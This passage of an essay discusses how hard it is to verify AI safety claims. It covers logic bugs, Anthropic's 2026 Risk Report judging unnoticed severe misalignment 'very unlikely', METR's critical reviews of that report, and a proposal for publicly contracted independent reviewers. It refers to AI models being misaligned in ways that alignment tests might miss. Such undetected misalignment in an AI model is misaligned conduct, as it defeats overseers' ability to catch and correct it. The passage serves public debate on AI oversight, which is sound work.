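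"The program does not crash" is an unusually convenient specification because it applies to almost any software. Many other faults break rules that nobody wrote down, such as when an online shop accepts the same voucher twice without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using AI to look for them, and the simplest worked best. AI can therefore help find logic bugs too, but without the guarantee that a proof gives.

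Misalignment is harder still to specify. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the case that its models pose little risk depends on a series of judgements. One is that unnoticed severe, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, and its own alignment tests. From some of this evidence, it concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". A computer can't check whether the supporting claims together justify "very unlikely", partly because the same blind spot could affect several of them.

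METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, giving less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

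The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on more data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with better access, the reviewers still had to use judgement.

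A prize for convincing METR would reward persuasive writing as well as safety. A government could instead pay reviewers a fixed fee whatever they conclude, require the developer to give them access, and guarantee their right to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it didn't, and it redacted nothing. A public contract could remove that veto power.
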